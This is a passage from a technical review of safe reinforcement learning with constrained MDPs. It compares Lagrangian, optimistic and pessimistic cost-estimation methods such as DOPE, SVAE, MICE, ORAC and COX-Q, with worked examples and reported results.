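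The problem is in the algorithms as well as the measure. Ordinary Lagrangian methods can oscillate around the solution indefinitely. When they do, only the average of their policies converges, and the strong total keeps growing even if the weak total stays at zero.

Müller and colleagues damp the oscillations by adding two terms to the Lagrangian, both weighted by τ. The first is the policy's entropy, which rewards random choices. The second, λ²/2, pulls the multiplier towards zero, as in Ding and Lavaei's update. With both terms, the problem has a unique solution, and the policy and multiplier move towards it together.

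This solution differs slightly from the original. In the three-option example without a bonus, where the budget is 0.2, its expected cost is about 0.40 at τ = 0.1 and 0.22 at τ = 0.01. Müller and colleagues therefore reduce τ for longer runs.

They prove that the strong total grows no faster than M^0.93, so the share of episodes that exceed the budget by any given amount tends to zero. But the guaranteed rate is very slow. Halving the bound on the average violation takes roughly 16,000 times as many episodes.

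Their simulations suggest that the method can do better than the bound. On random problems with five states, five actions and five steps per episode, the ordinary algorithm kept violating the constraint, while the regularised one settled down. Changing the ordinary algorithm's step size altered how fast it oscillated but not how far. They tuned the settings for these results by experiment. With the settings from the theorem, the benefit would take many episodes to appear.

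The theorem assumes a fixed reward and positive slack, and its small step sizes would make the algorithm slow to follow a fading bonus. In a run of a million episodes with the theorem's settings, the algorithm needs at least 140,000 episodes to shrink its measure of distance from the solution by about two-thirds. A bonus that fades over 100 episodes would move the solution long before λ could adjust. A designer can still use the theorem by switching the bonus off and restarting the algorithm, but the guarantee then covers only the episodes after the restart.

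*Learning Constrained Markov Decision Processes With Non-stationary Rewards and Constraints* (2024) studies changing rewards under a strong measure of constraint violation. Its analysis includes a term that grows with the amount of change, so a strong guarantee does not necessarily require a fixed reward.

### Convergence of the final policy

Many guarantees, including the one by Buckley and colleagues, apply to a mixture that picks one of the training policies at random for each episode. The designer has to store all these policies, and some may be far over budget. Most practitioners deploy the last policy, which these guarantees do not cover.

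*Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proves convergence for the last policy the algorithm produces. The method uses the augmented Lagrangian, which adds a penalty on squared excess cost. In each round, the algorithm finds an almost optimal policy for the current multiplier, with a stricter accuracy requirement than in the round before, and then updates the multiplier.

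To bring both the lost return and the violation below ε, the algorithm needs multiplier updates in proportion to 1/ε² and policy gradients in proportion to 1/ε⁶. Halving ε therefore takes 64 times as many gradients. In Müller and colleagues' result for the final policy in a known environment, the number of updates grows as 1/ε¹⁰, so halving ε takes about 1,000 times as many. The comparison is inexact because the two papers define an episode's length differently.

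Lu and colleagues assume a fixed reward and a starting distribution that gives every state some minimum probability. The second assumption removes the problem that curiosity is meant to solve, because an agent that sometimes starts in every room does not have to find its way there. The bound for each policy search also contains the inverse square of the minimum probability, so it worsens quickly as that probability falls. With 100 equally likely starting states, this factor is 10,000.

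In a small grid world with a cliff, Lu and colleagues' method converged smoothly, while an ordinary Lagrangian method oscillated and Müller and colleagues' method failed to reach the optimal policy. On larger robot tasks in Safety-Gymnasium, Lu and colleagues report performance comparable to established methods.

Even a perfect result about the final policy would not establish how much safety cost the agent incurs during training, which is when the curiosity bonus affects its behavior. *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs* (2026) states explicitly that such results concern the deployed policy, not the training that led to it.

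### Bonuses that depend on the policy's own visits

Some bonuses change with the current policy as well as with past data. Let v(s) be the share of time that a policy spends in state s. The entropy of its visits, −Σ v(s) ln v(s), is highest when the agent spends equal time in every state. *CIM* (Zheng, Ma and Wang, 2022) derives the corresponding bonus, −ln v(s) up to a constant, which is large in states that the current policy rarely visits.

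No fixed reward can replace this bonus. With two rooms, entropy is highest when the agent spends half its time in each. If a fixed reward makes one room better, the agent should always stay there. If it makes the rooms equally good, every split is equally good. No fixed reward therefore makes the even split the only best choice.

Entropy is a concave function of the visit distribution, so the entropy of the average of two distributions is at least the average of their entropies. Expected reward and cost are linear in the same distribution, and the possible distributions form a convex set. With positive slack, strong duality therefore still holds and λ* exists. The earlier bound on λ* also holds, with the entropy included in the total return.

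As an example, treat A, B and C as states and ignore the task reward. The best policy within the budget picks A in 80% of episodes and B and C in 10% each. The bonus −ln v is 0.22 for A and 2.30 for B and C. λ* is the difference, 2.08, which makes all three states equally attractive. This policy has an entropy of 0.64. Always choosing A has an entropy of zero and a slack of 0.2, so the bound on λ* is 0.64/0.2 = 3.2.

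An algorithm can reach such a solution by solving a series of problems with fixed rewards, a procedure called the Frank–Wolfe method:

1. Start from a policy within the budget and calculate its visit distribution.
2. Hold the bonus fixed at −ln v(s).
3. Find the best policy for this bonus within the cost budget.
4. Mix a small share of the new policy into the current one, and repeat from the new visit distribution.

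The small share matters because an agent that switched completely to the new policy would go to the least visited states, make them the most visited, and then leave them again.

Zheng and colleagues cite a 2019 result by Hazan and colleagues that, without a cost budget, this approach reaches any desired accuracy, provided the bonus does not change too abruptly with the visit distribution. Entropy fails this condition because −ln v grows without limit as v approaches zero, but adding a small constant inside the logarithm fixes this.

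The argument extends to a cost budget. If every policy in a mixture is within the budget, the mixture is too. Step 3 is an ordinary constrained MDP with a fixed reward, so the standard guarantees apply to it. However, the agent may exceed the budget while it learns each new policy.

The augmented Lagrangian has a similar structure. With a penalty strength β, Lu and colleagues show that the agent in effect maximises the reward

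r − c × max(0, λ + β(J_C − d)),

which changes with the policy because J_C does. They prove convergence by using the fact that the objective is concave in the visit distribution. State entropy shares this property, so a similar proof may be possible for an entropy bonus. Their assumption about starting states would also keep the bonus finite. With 100 equally likely starting states and a discount factor of 0.99, −ln v(s) could never exceed about 9.2.

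A bonus can also depend on both current and past visits. MADE, another exploration method that Zheng and colleagues describe, maximises Σ √(v(s)/v̄(s)), where v̄ is the average visit distribution of all earlier policies. This objective is concave in v when v̄ is fixed. But v̄ changes with every new policy, so a proof would have to account for that change as well as for a reward that depends on the policy.

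## Should uncertainty raise or lower the cost estimates?

A higher Lagrange multiplier deters the agent from an action only if the cost critic predicts that the action is costly. In the three-option example, suppose the untried option C has a lasting weighted bonus of 5 and the critic predicts a cost of 0 for it. C scores 5 whatever the value of λ, while A scores 1 and B scores 3 − λ, so the agent always picks C. The true cost of C is 1, so with K = 0.1 each update raises λ by 0.08. This lowers only the score of B, which the agent wasn't using and whose cost the critic predicted correctly, so the agent keeps picking C.

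The violations end only when the critic learns C's cost. Suppose each visit moves its estimate ĉ by 1% of the remaining distance to the true cost. The agent gives up C once λĉ reaches 4, the gap between C's bonus and A's reward. This takes 73 updates, compared with 25 for a critic that is correct from the start. By then ĉ is 0.52 and λ is 7.8, nearly twice what a correct critic would need, and B scores −4.8. Because λ has to reach 4/ĉ, an estimate of 0.1 would require a λ of 40. If the designer caps λ at 5, the violations continue until ĉ reaches 0.8.

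Before more data arrive, subtracting an uncertainty term from the cost estimate makes it optimistic, and adding one makes it pessimistic. Practical methods exist for both. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explores with a lower bound on cost, while *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) adds an intrinsic cost to the environment's own. Theoretical results show more clearly what each approach can guarantee.

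### Costs for the policy and costs for the multiplier

The policy ranks actions by predicted cost, but the dual update can use measured costs, which show a violation even when the critic is wrong. Many theoretical algorithms use estimated costs for both. With these algorithms, if the estimate for C stays at 0, always choosing C appears to be 0.2 under budget, so λ falls to zero while the agent incurs five times the permitted cost.

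The table shows how long the agent keeps choosing C under different combinations. The optimistic estimate is 1 − 1/√n after n visits, and λ starts at 2.

| Estimated cost of C | Cost used for λ | Updates in a row with C | λ at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (correct) | measured | 25 | 4.0 |
| 1 − 1/√n | measured | 36 | 4.9 |
| 1 − 1/√n | estimated | 50 | 4.7 |
| 0, never corrected | measured | no end | rises without limit |
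| 0, never corrected | estimated | no end | falls to 0 |

A designer can therefore lower the critic's cost estimates to encourage exploration and still set λ from measured costs. In the example, this avoids 14 of the 25 extra violations that optimism causes.

### Lowering the estimate

Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs*, analyse an agent that starts without knowing the rewards, costs or transition probabilities. Their algorithm OptCMDP-bonus uses one uncertainty term, u, for both objective and constraint. They state the objective as a cost to minimise and subtract u from it, which is the same as adding u to a reward. In the notation used so far, the agent plans with

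r̃ = r̂ + u and c̃ = ĉ − u,

where r̂ and ĉ are averages of past observations. The term u has two parts. One is proportional to 1/√n, where n counts the visits to an action in a given state and at a given step of the episode. The other is H times the uncertainty about the next state, because a wrong prediction of the next state can misjudge the remaining cost by at most H when each step costs at most 1. Before every episode, the algorithm solves the whole constrained problem with these estimates.

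Lowering the costs keeps the best policy available to the agent. The proof runs as follows.

1. With high probability, every true reward, cost and transition probability lies within its margin of error.
2. At each state and action, u is then at least as large as the error in the cost plus the effect of the error in the transitions.
3. Adding up these differences along an episode shows that no policy's estimated total cost exceeds its true total cost.
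4. Every policy that is truly within budget therefore passes the estimated constraint, including the best one.
5. The same argument for rewards shows that the chosen policy's estimated return is at least the best achievable return.

The gap between estimated and true values limits both kinds of loss. The chosen policy's estimated cost is within budget, so its true cost can exceed the budget by at most the amount it was underestimated. That amount shrinks as the agent collects data on the actions it uses.

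Suppose C keeps its bonus of 5 and its estimated cost after n visits is 1 − 1/√n. The solution then uses C in a fraction 0.2/(1 − 1/√n) of episodes, which is 40% after four visits, 25% after 25 and 22% after 100. The total excess cost after n visits is roughly 2√n. After 10,000 episodes, it is about 90 units on top of the permitted total of 2,000.

Efroni and colleagues prove that total regret and total violation both grow no faster than √M over M episodes, apart from logarithms and a constant term. Both totals are strong, meaning that good episodes don't offset bad ones. With |S| states, |A| actions and H steps per episode, the growing part of the bound is H²|S|√(|A|M). For ten states, four actions and ten steps, this is 2,000√M. No algorithm can exceed the budget by more than 10M in such a problem, so the bound is uninformative until M passes 40,000, even without the omitted factors.

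The constant term is a bigger obstacle. If any action can lead to any of the ten states, the constant is more than 400 million for OptCMDP-bonus, so the bound isn't useful until after 40 million episodes. For OptCMDP, a slower algorithm that searches over all plausible transition models, the constant is below 70,000. The difference arises because subtracting u at every step can make the predicted total cost far too low. In this example, the true total is between 0 and 10, but the lower limit for the estimate is about −316.

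### Optimism with a multiplier

Efroni and colleagues also analyse a primal-dual version, which updates the policy and λ a little after each episode. It applies the same u to rewards and costs, and updates λ using the lowered cost estimate. The bounds again grow as √M, but they hold only for weak totals, which allow cancellation. They left open whether a Lagrangian method could do better, and Müller and colleagues later proved that it can.

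Ding, Wei and colleagues (2020), in *Provably Efficient Safe Exploration via Primal-Dual Policy Optimization*, extend the approach to problems with infinitely many states. They require total utility to be at least some value instead of requiring total cost to be at most d. If each step's utility is 1 − c, the two constraints are equivalent, and adding a bonus to utility means subtracting it from cost. Each episode of their algorithm has three stages:

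1. It shifts the policy towards actions with high estimated reward plus λ times estimated utility.
2. It updates λ from the estimated utility and keeps it between zero and 2H/ξ, where ξ is the safety slack.
3. It fits new value estimates to all past data by least squares and adds an uncertainty bonus to both reward and utility.

The bonus is large for combinations of features that the agent has rarely seen. If each state-action pair has its own feature, the bonus becomes count-based. Up to logarithmic factors, regret and violation both grow no faster than the number of features times H^2.5 √T, where H is the episode length and T is the total number of steps. These bounds don't depend on the number of states, but they require the rewards, utilities and transition probabilities to be linear in known features, a requirement far too strong for most neural-network critics to meet. The violation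 bound also lets episodes that stay under the safety budget offset episodes that exceed it.

An optimistic cost estimate also changes the size of the curiosity bonus. If the agent adds ηb to the reward and subtracts κb from the cost, its score for an action is

r̂ + ηb − λ(ĉ − κb) = r̂ − λĉ + (η + κλ)b.

The effective bonus weight is η + κλ, so it rises after the agent exceeds the budget. With η = 5 and κ = 1, it is 7 at λ = 2 and 10 at λ = 5. If the estimated cost of the unvisited C were 0 − 1 = −1, C would score 5 + λ, and every violation would make it more attractive. The primal-dual algorithm by Efroni and colleagues prevents this by replacing negative predicted totals with zero. C then scores 5 again, and its score starts to fall only when its estimated cost rises above zero as data come in.

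### Raising the estimate

Optimism is unsuitable if the policy has to stay within budget throughout training. Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues (2021), in *DOPE*, therefore raise the cost estimates but keep the optimism about reward. Let w be the uncertainty about an action's immediate reward or cost, and let v be H times the uncertainty about its next state. DOPE plans with

c̃ = ĉ + w + v and r̃ = r̂ + (H/ξ)(3w + v).

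A pessimistic cost term reduces the effective bonus by λ(w + v), so exploration stops if λ is too high. DOPE's reward bonus is much larger than its addition to cost when the slack is small. If rewards are between 0 and 1 per step, the earlier bound implies that λ* is at most H/ξ without a bonus. For any λ up to H/ξ, DOPE's reward bonus is at least as large as the added penalty for uncertain cost.

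DOPE is also optimistic about transitions, choosing the policy together with the most favourable transition model consistent with the data. This model could make a policy's cost look too low, but v is large enough to cover the error.

At first the raised costs may leave no policy within the estimated budget. During this period, DOPE needs to run a policy whose expected cost is known and below d. The data from that policy reduce the uncertainty along its path until its raised cost estimate fits within the budget. The planning problem then has a solution, and DOPE can begin to explore. The initial period grows as |S|²|A|H⁴/ξ², so halving the slack ξ makes it four times as long.

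Bura and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every policy DOPE uses has an expected cost within the budget. DOPE's regret grows no faster than |S|H³√(|A|M)/ξ, ignoring logarithmic factors.

DOPE was tested on a simulated media player that chooses between a fast and a slow connection in each of ten steps. The player had to avoid an empty buffer while using the fast connection no more than five times on average. Over 20 runs, OptCMDP had the lowest regret but substantially exceeded this budget. DOPE and OptPess-LP never violated it. OptPess-LP is an earlier algorithm that uses raised costs and a reward bonus but no optimism about transitions. It had much higher regret than DOPE because it kept returning to the known safe policy. The formula for DOPE's initial period gives about 550,000 episodes for this player, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, so even DOPE requires a lot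 of data.

Raising the critic's estimates alone would not give a Lagrangian method this guarantee. In the first row of the earlier table, the critic already assigns C the highest possible cost, yet the agent exceeds the budget for 25 updates because λ starts too low. DOPE avoids this delay by solving the full constrained problem before each episode.

### The price of caution

Suppose the agent can also choose option E, which has a reward of 4 and a true cost of 0. The best policy always chooses E and has a return of 4. If the agent has no cost data on E and assumes a cost of 1, it can choose E in only one out of five episodes. If it chooses A in the others, its return is 1.6.

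Each visit to E helps correct the estimate. If the pessimistic estimate is 1/√n after n visits, the permitted share rises to 40% after four visits and 100% after 25. Those 25 visits take about 47 episodes on average, whereas an agent with an optimistic estimate could make them in 25.

Under a pessimistic estimate, the delay can become permanent when the budget has no slack. If A cost 0.2, it would use the whole budget, and any mixture of A with an option estimated at 1 would exceed the budget. The agent would never choose E, so it would never learn that E's true cost is zero.

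*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) shows how to make a learned cost critic pessimistic by adding a multiple of the model's uncertainty to the cost of each step and then training the critic with standard methods. The critic's prediction is an upper bound on the cost of a known policy, obtained without searching for the worst plausible model. The method adds this prediction to the cost already incurred in an episode and compares the sum with the budget.

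Small uncertainty penalties add up over a long task. With a discount factor of 0.99, a penalty of 0.1 at every step raises the critic's cost estimate by 10 if the task never ends. That is 40% of a budget of 25.

### When costs show no variance

The size of the uncertainty term matters as well as its sign. An agent could need less data if it shrank the term for actions whose observed outcomes hardly vary, but this is risky for safety costs. Suppose an action causes a collision with cost 1 on 2% of visits, and the limit is an average cost of 0.01 per visit. The first 100 visits have a 13% chance of producing no collision. If that happens, the observed mean and variance are both zero, so an uncertainty term based only on variance is also zero.

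Zuo, Stradi and colleagues (2026), in *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints*, prove that a valid cost test cannot use such a term. They compare an action with a constant, safe cost and an action that usually has the same cost but occasionally has a much higher one. Until the high cost occurs, the data are identical. Any rule that declares actions safe, with an error probability of at most δ, must therefore keep a margin at zero observed variance. For large enough n, this margin is at least

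(1 − τ) ln(1/δ)/(4n),

where τ is the highest mean cost allowed for a decision.

Their algorithm, SVAE, gives rewards a bonus that shrinks when observed rewards and predicted next-state values vary little. Its cost term ignores variance and is proportional to 1/√n. SVAE subtracts this term from the estimated cost, which makes the estimate optimistic. It rules out an action only if even the lowered estimate exceeds τ, or if the action has led to a state from which no permitted action remains.

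A test that rules actions out can fail in the opposite way, by rejecting a safe action. With τ = 0.5, an action that costs 0.6 with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise is safe, because its mean cost is 0.48. There is a 33% chance that the first five visits all cost 0.6. If they do, an agent that uses no margin would rule the action out and might never try it again. Zuo and colleagues prove that this kind of test needs a margin too, with τ in place of 1 − τ in the formula.

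The proof requires less than SVAE's design provides. It rules out a cost term that vanishes when the variance does, but it would allow a variance-based term with an added margin proportional to 1/n. SVAE's reward bonus already includes such a margin. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) subtracts a Bernstein-style term from cost, and such terms normally combine a variance part with a 1/n part.

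The choice affects how quickly the agent can rely on its data. With ten states, four actions, ten steps, 100,000 episodes and δ = 0.01, SVAE's cost term after 10,000 visits is 0.075, while the reward bonus for the last step, at zero observed variance, is 0.014.

SVAE's total violation, counted so that safe steps do not offset unsafe ones, grows no faster than H√(|S||A|M), apart from logarithms and a constant term. If every unsafe action exceeds the threshold τ by at least a fixed gap, the violation grows only logarithmically. Regret also depends on a measure of how hard it is to identify unsafe actions. An action that exceeds the threshold by 0.1 adds 100 to this measure, and one that exceeds it by 0.01 adds 10,000. A lower bound of the same type shows that regret still depends on this difficulty when rewards have low variance.

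An ensemble of cost critics may have the same weakness. If its members all train on data with no collisions, they may all predict a cost of zero. Their low disagreement would then make the estimate look more certain than the number of visits justifies.

### Choosing a sign

Adjusting the cost estimates for uncertainty may be unnecessary when training violations are harmless, λ follows measured costs, and the critic learns quickly. In the opening example, the run of violations ends after 28 updates with a critic that corrects 10% of its error per visit, three updates later than with a perfect critic. The adjustment is easier to justify when high costs are rare, the critic learns slowly, or λ has a low cap.

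Lowering the estimates suits a designer who mainly wants a good final policy and can tolerate violations during training, for example in a simulator. The agent corrects estimates that are too low by visiting the states they make attractive, but estimates that are too high can persist because they keep the agent away. A curiosity bonus already encourages some of these visits, so the designer should count the optimistic cost term as part of the bonus when choosing η.

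Raising the estimates suits training in which each violation causes real damage. It requires slack in the budget, and a guarantee from the first episode also requires a known safe policy. The curiosity bonus then has to outweigh the added cost, or the agent will stop exploring. If the bonus and the added cost use the same b, the effective bonus weight is η − κλ. With η = 5 and κ = 1, this weight falls to 3 at λ = 2 and to zero at λ = 5.

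The guarantees also require an uncertainty term at least as large as the true error. Visit counts can provide one in small problems with known numbers of states and actions. In large networks, random network distillation error and ensemble disagreement are not guaranteed to be that large, so adding either one to the estimated cost may still leave the estimate too low.

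## What have experiments with uncertainty terms on cost critics found?

Three recent deep reinforcement learning methods adjust neural networks' cost estimates, but in different directions. MICE raises the estimates near states already found to be dangerous. ORAC lowers them where its critics' estimates differ, but only while it collects data. COX-Q also explores with lowered estimates, but limits how much they can influence the agent. None of the three uses a curiosity bonus, so their results are only indirect evidence about combining one with a cost budget.

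### Why learned critics underestimate cost

An agent that tries to reduce its cost prefers actions with low cost estimates, so it tends to select actions whose cost the critic underestimates, even if the critic's errors average zero. Suppose two actions both have a true cost of 1, and the critic's estimate for each is equally likely to be 0.5 too high or 0.5 too low. The lower estimate is 0.5 in three cases out of four and 1.5 in the fourth, so it averages 0.75. With ten such actions, the lowest estimate is almost always 0.5.

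*Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, the 2025 conference paper that introduced MICE, extends this argument to policies that change gradually. When the agent is over budget, each update changes the policy to lower predicted cost. The prediction falls partly because the real cost falls and partly because the critic's error grows. The critic also learns from its own predictions about the next state, so a low estimate in one state spreads to the states that lead there.

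The MICE experiments measured the bias by comparing critics' predictions with the average discounted cost of 1,000 episodes under the same policy. They tested the PID Lagrangian method and constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which recalculates its multiplier from scratch at every update. The critics in both methods consistently underestimated cost during training. Wu, Tang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* that such errors affect the multiplier as well as the policy when both updates use the cost estimate.

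A curiosity bonus would probably increase the bias, since it sends the agent to unfamiliar states, where the critic's errors are larger. In the example with two actions, increasing the errors from 0.5 to 1 doubles the average underestimate from 0.25 to 0.5.

### MICE: a cost for remembered danger

MICE stands for memory-driven intrinsic cost estimation. It adds an intrinsic cost c_I, which the agent computes itself, to the environment's cost c. The calculation has four steps:

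1. Store the states in which the latest policy incurred a cost.
2. Compress each stored state into a shorter list of numbers with a fixed random matrix, which roughly preserves the distances between states.
3. Compress the current state in the same way, find its ten nearest neighbours in the memory, and convert each distance l into a similarity, 0.001/(l² + 0.001).
4. Add up the ten similarities and take the square root. This is c_I, before normalisation.

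A state identical to all ten neighbours has an intrinsic cost of √10, or about 3.2. The cost falls to 2.2 if the squared distance to each neighbour is 0.001, and to 0.1 if it is 1.

The similarity formula comes from Never Give Up, a curiosity method that uses it to estimate how often the agent has seen similar states. Never Give Up gives smaller bonuses for familiar states, whereas MICE adds a larger intrinsic cost to states that resemble known dangers. This intrinsic cost therefore doesn't measure epistemic uncertainty, since it is close to zero for both completely unfamiliar states and familiar safe ones.

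In the three-option example, MICE would not discourage the first visit to C, but it could shorten the run of violations that follows. Without MICE, with a bonus of 5 on C and a critic that corrects 1% of its error per visit, the agent chose C for 73 updates in a row. If MICE adds a weighted intrinsic cost of 1 to C from the first visit onwards, the critic learns towards a cost of 2 instead of 1, and the agent stops choosing C after 45 updates. If the dual update also counts the intrinsic cost, the run lasts 31 updates.

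A permanent extra cost would make the agent too cautious, so MICE multiplies c_I by a weight β and trains the critic on c + βc_I. After the n-th update, the new weight is

β′ = max(0, γⁿ(β − αε/c_I)),

where α is the critic's step size, γ is the discount factor and ε is the estimated cost minus the true one. The true value is unknown, so MICE substitutes the discounted cost of sampled episodes. If the critic is 2 too low, α = 0.1 and c_I = 0.5, the term in brackets is 0.4 higher than the old β. An overestimate lowers it.

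The factor γⁿ shrinks the correction with each update, whether or not the critic has become accurate. At γ = 0.99, the factor is 0.37 after 100 updates and below 0.01 after 500. If a curiosity bonus then leads the agent into a new area, the formula barely raises β there, however large the error is. The convergence proof relies on the correction fading. The proof also assumes that the critic is a lookup table and that the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often, so it does not cover neural networks.

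The intrinsic cost can be added to two existing algorithms. For each update, CPO approximates return and cost as linear functions of the policy's parameters, then takes the step that most improves return while keeping predicted cost within budget and the new policy close to the old one. MICE-CPO adds the intrinsic cost term βc_I to the new policy's predicted cost. If the current policy is over budget, MICE-CPO leaves reward out of the update and reduces the combined cost as fast as possible.

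In MICE-PIDLag, the policy follows the reward gradient minus λ times the gradient of the combined cost, and the PID rule sets λ from an excess cost that includes the intrinsic part. While β is positive, the method therefore behaves as if the budget were smaller. For example, if intrinsic costs add up to 5 per episode and the budget is 25, the controller's target for the actual cost is 20.

There is also a proven limit on the cost of the next policy under MICE-CPO. With I for the expected total of βc_I, and with the settings used in the experiments, the limit is

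d − I + 1,400ε_max,

where ε_max is the largest average cost advantage of the new policy in any state. An ε_max of only 0.1 adds 140 to a budget of 25. The bound gives little assurance in practice, so the case for MICE rests on its experiments.

### Results for MICE

The main experiments covered four navigation tasks and four running tasks with speed limits. Every method trained for 10 million steps with six random seeds and a budget of 25 per episode. The baselines were the PID Lagrangian method; CUP, a projection method; and Saute and Simmer, which add the remaining budget to the agent's state.

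MICE kept costs below the budget throughout training in the running tasks. Saute and Simmer did about as well on cost but had lower returns. PID had a higher return than MICE in one of these tasks, HalfCheetah, but only by exceeding the budget. In the navigation tasks, MICE reduced violations with similar or better returns than the baselines. The results are learning curves, without a table of final returns and costs, so the size of these differences is hard to judge. MICE learns only from data that its current policy collects, so its cost curves show the costs the agent incurred during training.

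One ablation replaced the intrinsic cost with a constant of 3, 5 or 15. Returns fell, and violations were more frequent with 5 than with 3, so a larger constant did not reliably make the agent safer. A constant raises the cost estimates for safe and dangerous states alike, so it gives the policy no information about which to avoid.

Another comparison used a standard remedy for biased critics, training two and taking the higher cost estimate. This reduced the underestimation in two navigation tasks but did not remove it, because the two networks tend to make similar mistakes. MICE brought the error closer to zero. Comparing each state with more remembered dangers made the policy safer but slowed training. The random compression saved time without lowering returns or increasing violations.

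These results support adding cost selectively near known dangers. They don't show what happens when a separate incentive keeps sending the agent to places the memory doesn't cover.

### ORAC: exploring with optimistic costs

*Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* addresses the opposite concern, that cautious agents explore too little. Its method, ORAC, builds on worst-case soft actor-critic (WCSAC), which limits the average cost of the highest-cost episodes. With a setting of 0.25, for example, the average over the highest-cost quarter of episodes must stay within budget. This is stricter than limiting the average over all episodes. An agent that overestimates the cost of an unfamiliar route may never try it.

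ORAC is off-policy, meaning that its target policy learns from data that a separate exploration policy collects. The target policy is the one the designer will deploy, and ORAC trains it with WCSAC's usual updates. The exploration policy shifts the target policy's actions towards higher possible reward and lower possible cost.

For reward, ORAC has two critics and uses their mean plus β_R times their standard deviation. If they predict 20 and 24 and β_R is 4, the optimistic estimate is 22 + 4 × 2 = 30. For cost, it has two or five critics, each predicting a distribution of costs as a list of quantiles. A quantile is a level that the cost stays below with a given probability. ORAC subtracts β_C times the critics' standard deviation from each quantile, then averages the highest ones. The subtraction makes the estimate optimistic where the agent lacks knowledge, while averaging the highest quantiles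 still accounts for high costs that occur by chance.

The exploration policy increases Q̂_r − λ̄Q̂_C, where the hats mark the optimistic estimates. The weight on cost is

λ̄ = max(0, λ − (d − Q̂_C)).

With λ = 3 and d = 10, an optimistic cost of 8 lowers the weight on cost to 1, and an optimistic cost of 12 raises it to 5. ORAC therefore gives more weight to reward when the predicted cost is below the budget.

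This formula subtracts an amount of cost from λ, which is measured in units of reward, so its effect depends on the scale of the rewards. If every reward were ten times as large, λ would be about 30, and the same two predictions would change it only to 28 and 32. A large curiosity bonus that raised λ would weaken the adjustment in the same way.

ORAC also limits the size of the shift. Under its formula, a setting of 4 moves a one-dimensional action by four standard deviations of the target policy. The setting falls linearly to zero during training, and the size of the shift does not depend on how close the agent is to the budget. According to its paper, ORAC does not guarantee safe exploration. It is designed only to produce a safe policy at deployment.

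### Results for ORAC

The clearest result comes from GuardedMaze, where the agent can reach its goal by a short or a long path. The short path costs 2, or 20 if a guard is present. The long path always costs 4, and the budget is 5. With a 15% chance of a guard, the short path costs 4.7 on average, so it satisfies a budget on average cost, but it violates a limit on the worst 5% of episodes, which all cost 20.

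The table shows how many of ten runs learned to take the long path.

| Chance of a guard | Ordinary Lagrangian method | WCSAC | ORAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 0 | 6 | 10 |
| 10% | 0 | 3 | 8 |

ORAC also needed fewer steps than WCSAC. At the higher guard probability, it averaged 230,000 steps to WCSAC's 308,000, with each failure counted as 500,000. Agents got stuck in early experiments, so the maze included a reward of 1 in one corner to encourage them to explore the long path. This reward is not a curiosity bonus, because it does not depend on visits or uncertainty, but the need for it suggests that optimistic estimates alone were not enough.

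The next table compares final policies in two robot tasks after 5 million training steps. Results are averaged over ten seeds, and the budget of 10 applied to the worst half or worst quarter of episodes.

| Task and constraint | WCSAC: return, constrained cost | ORAC: return, constrained cost |
|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1, worst half | 33.8, 8.7 | 34.2, 8.9 |
| PointGoal1, worst quarter | 32.1, 10.6 | 32.8, 10.0 |
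| PointButton1, worst half | 14.2, 11.9 | 13.9, 9.6 |
| PointButton1, worst quarter | 10.1, 11.4 | 11.2, 12.7 |

ORAC met three of the four limits and WCSAC met one. The differences in return are smaller than the reported spread, which was about 3 on PointButton1. An ordinary Lagrangian method had a return of 35.1 on PointGoal1, but its average cost was 15.5.

ORAC's gain was larger in CityLearn, a simulation in which the agent manages a building's energy use and must prepare for power cuts. ORAC's return was −1,299, compared with −1,418 for WCSAC. The worst 5% of episodes had a safety cost of about 700 with either method, within the budget of 720. During power cuts, ORAC violated the temperature limit in 65% of time steps and WCSAC in 70%.

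Ablations on PointButton1 suggest that the result is sensitive to tuning. The cost in the worst half of episodes was 14.3, 9.6 and 10.3 with β_C at 0.5, 1 and 1.5, and 11.7, 9.6 and 13.5 with β_R at 2, 4 and 5. Only the main experiment's values, β_C = 1 and β_R = 4, kept this cost below 10, but the alternatives used four seeds instead of ten. The number of cost critics had no steady effect. ORAC's cost was 9.9 with two critics, 14.6 with three, 9.6 with five and 14.1 with eight.

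There was no ablation with β_C set to zero, so these experiments don't separate the effect of optimistic costs from that of optimistic rewards. The learning curves come from evaluation runs, so they don't show how much cost the exploration policy incurred while collecting data.

### COX-Q: limiting the cost of optimism

*Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (Li, Kooij and Spaan, 2026) addresses that omission. Its method, COX-Q, applies the cost budget to data collection as well as the final policy. Like ORAC, it shifts the target policy's actions in a promising direction, but it chooses the direction and the size of the shift separately.

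If the critics' mean predicted cost is within budget, the agent explores in the direction that raises the optimistic reward estimate. (The pseudocode differs from the text by including cost in this case too.) If the predicted cost is over budget, the agent starts from g_r − λg_c, where g_r and g_c are the directions in which the optimistic reward and cost estimates rise fastest. If this combined direction would lower the reward estimate or raise the cost estimate, the agent uses the closest direction that does neither.

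Suppose an action has two components with equal variance, λ = 1, the reward gradient is g_r = (3, 0) and the cost gradient is g_c = (1, 1). The combined direction is g_r − λg_c = (2, −1). Moving in that direction raises the cost estimate in proportion to 2 × 1 − 1 × 1 = 1, even though the formula already subtracts the cost gradient. COX-Q removes the part of the direction that lies along g_c, which leaves (1.5, −1.5). Moving in this new direction still raises the reward estimate but leaves the optimistic cost estimate unchanged.

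The size of the step depends on the critics' mean cost estimate, not the optimistic one:

- If the step would lower the mean estimate, the agent takes the largest step allowed.
- If it would raise the estimate but the agent is still within budget, the agent goes no further than the point where the estimate reaches the budget.
- If it would raise the estimate and the agent is already over budget, the shift is zero.

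For example, if the budget is 10, the mean estimate is 8 and the estimate rises by 4 per unit of step, the agent can move by at most 0.5. In the previous example, where the agent is over budget, it takes the step (1.5, −1.5) only if that would lower the mean estimate. Even when the shift is zero, the agent samples its actions from its target policy, so it can still incur costs.

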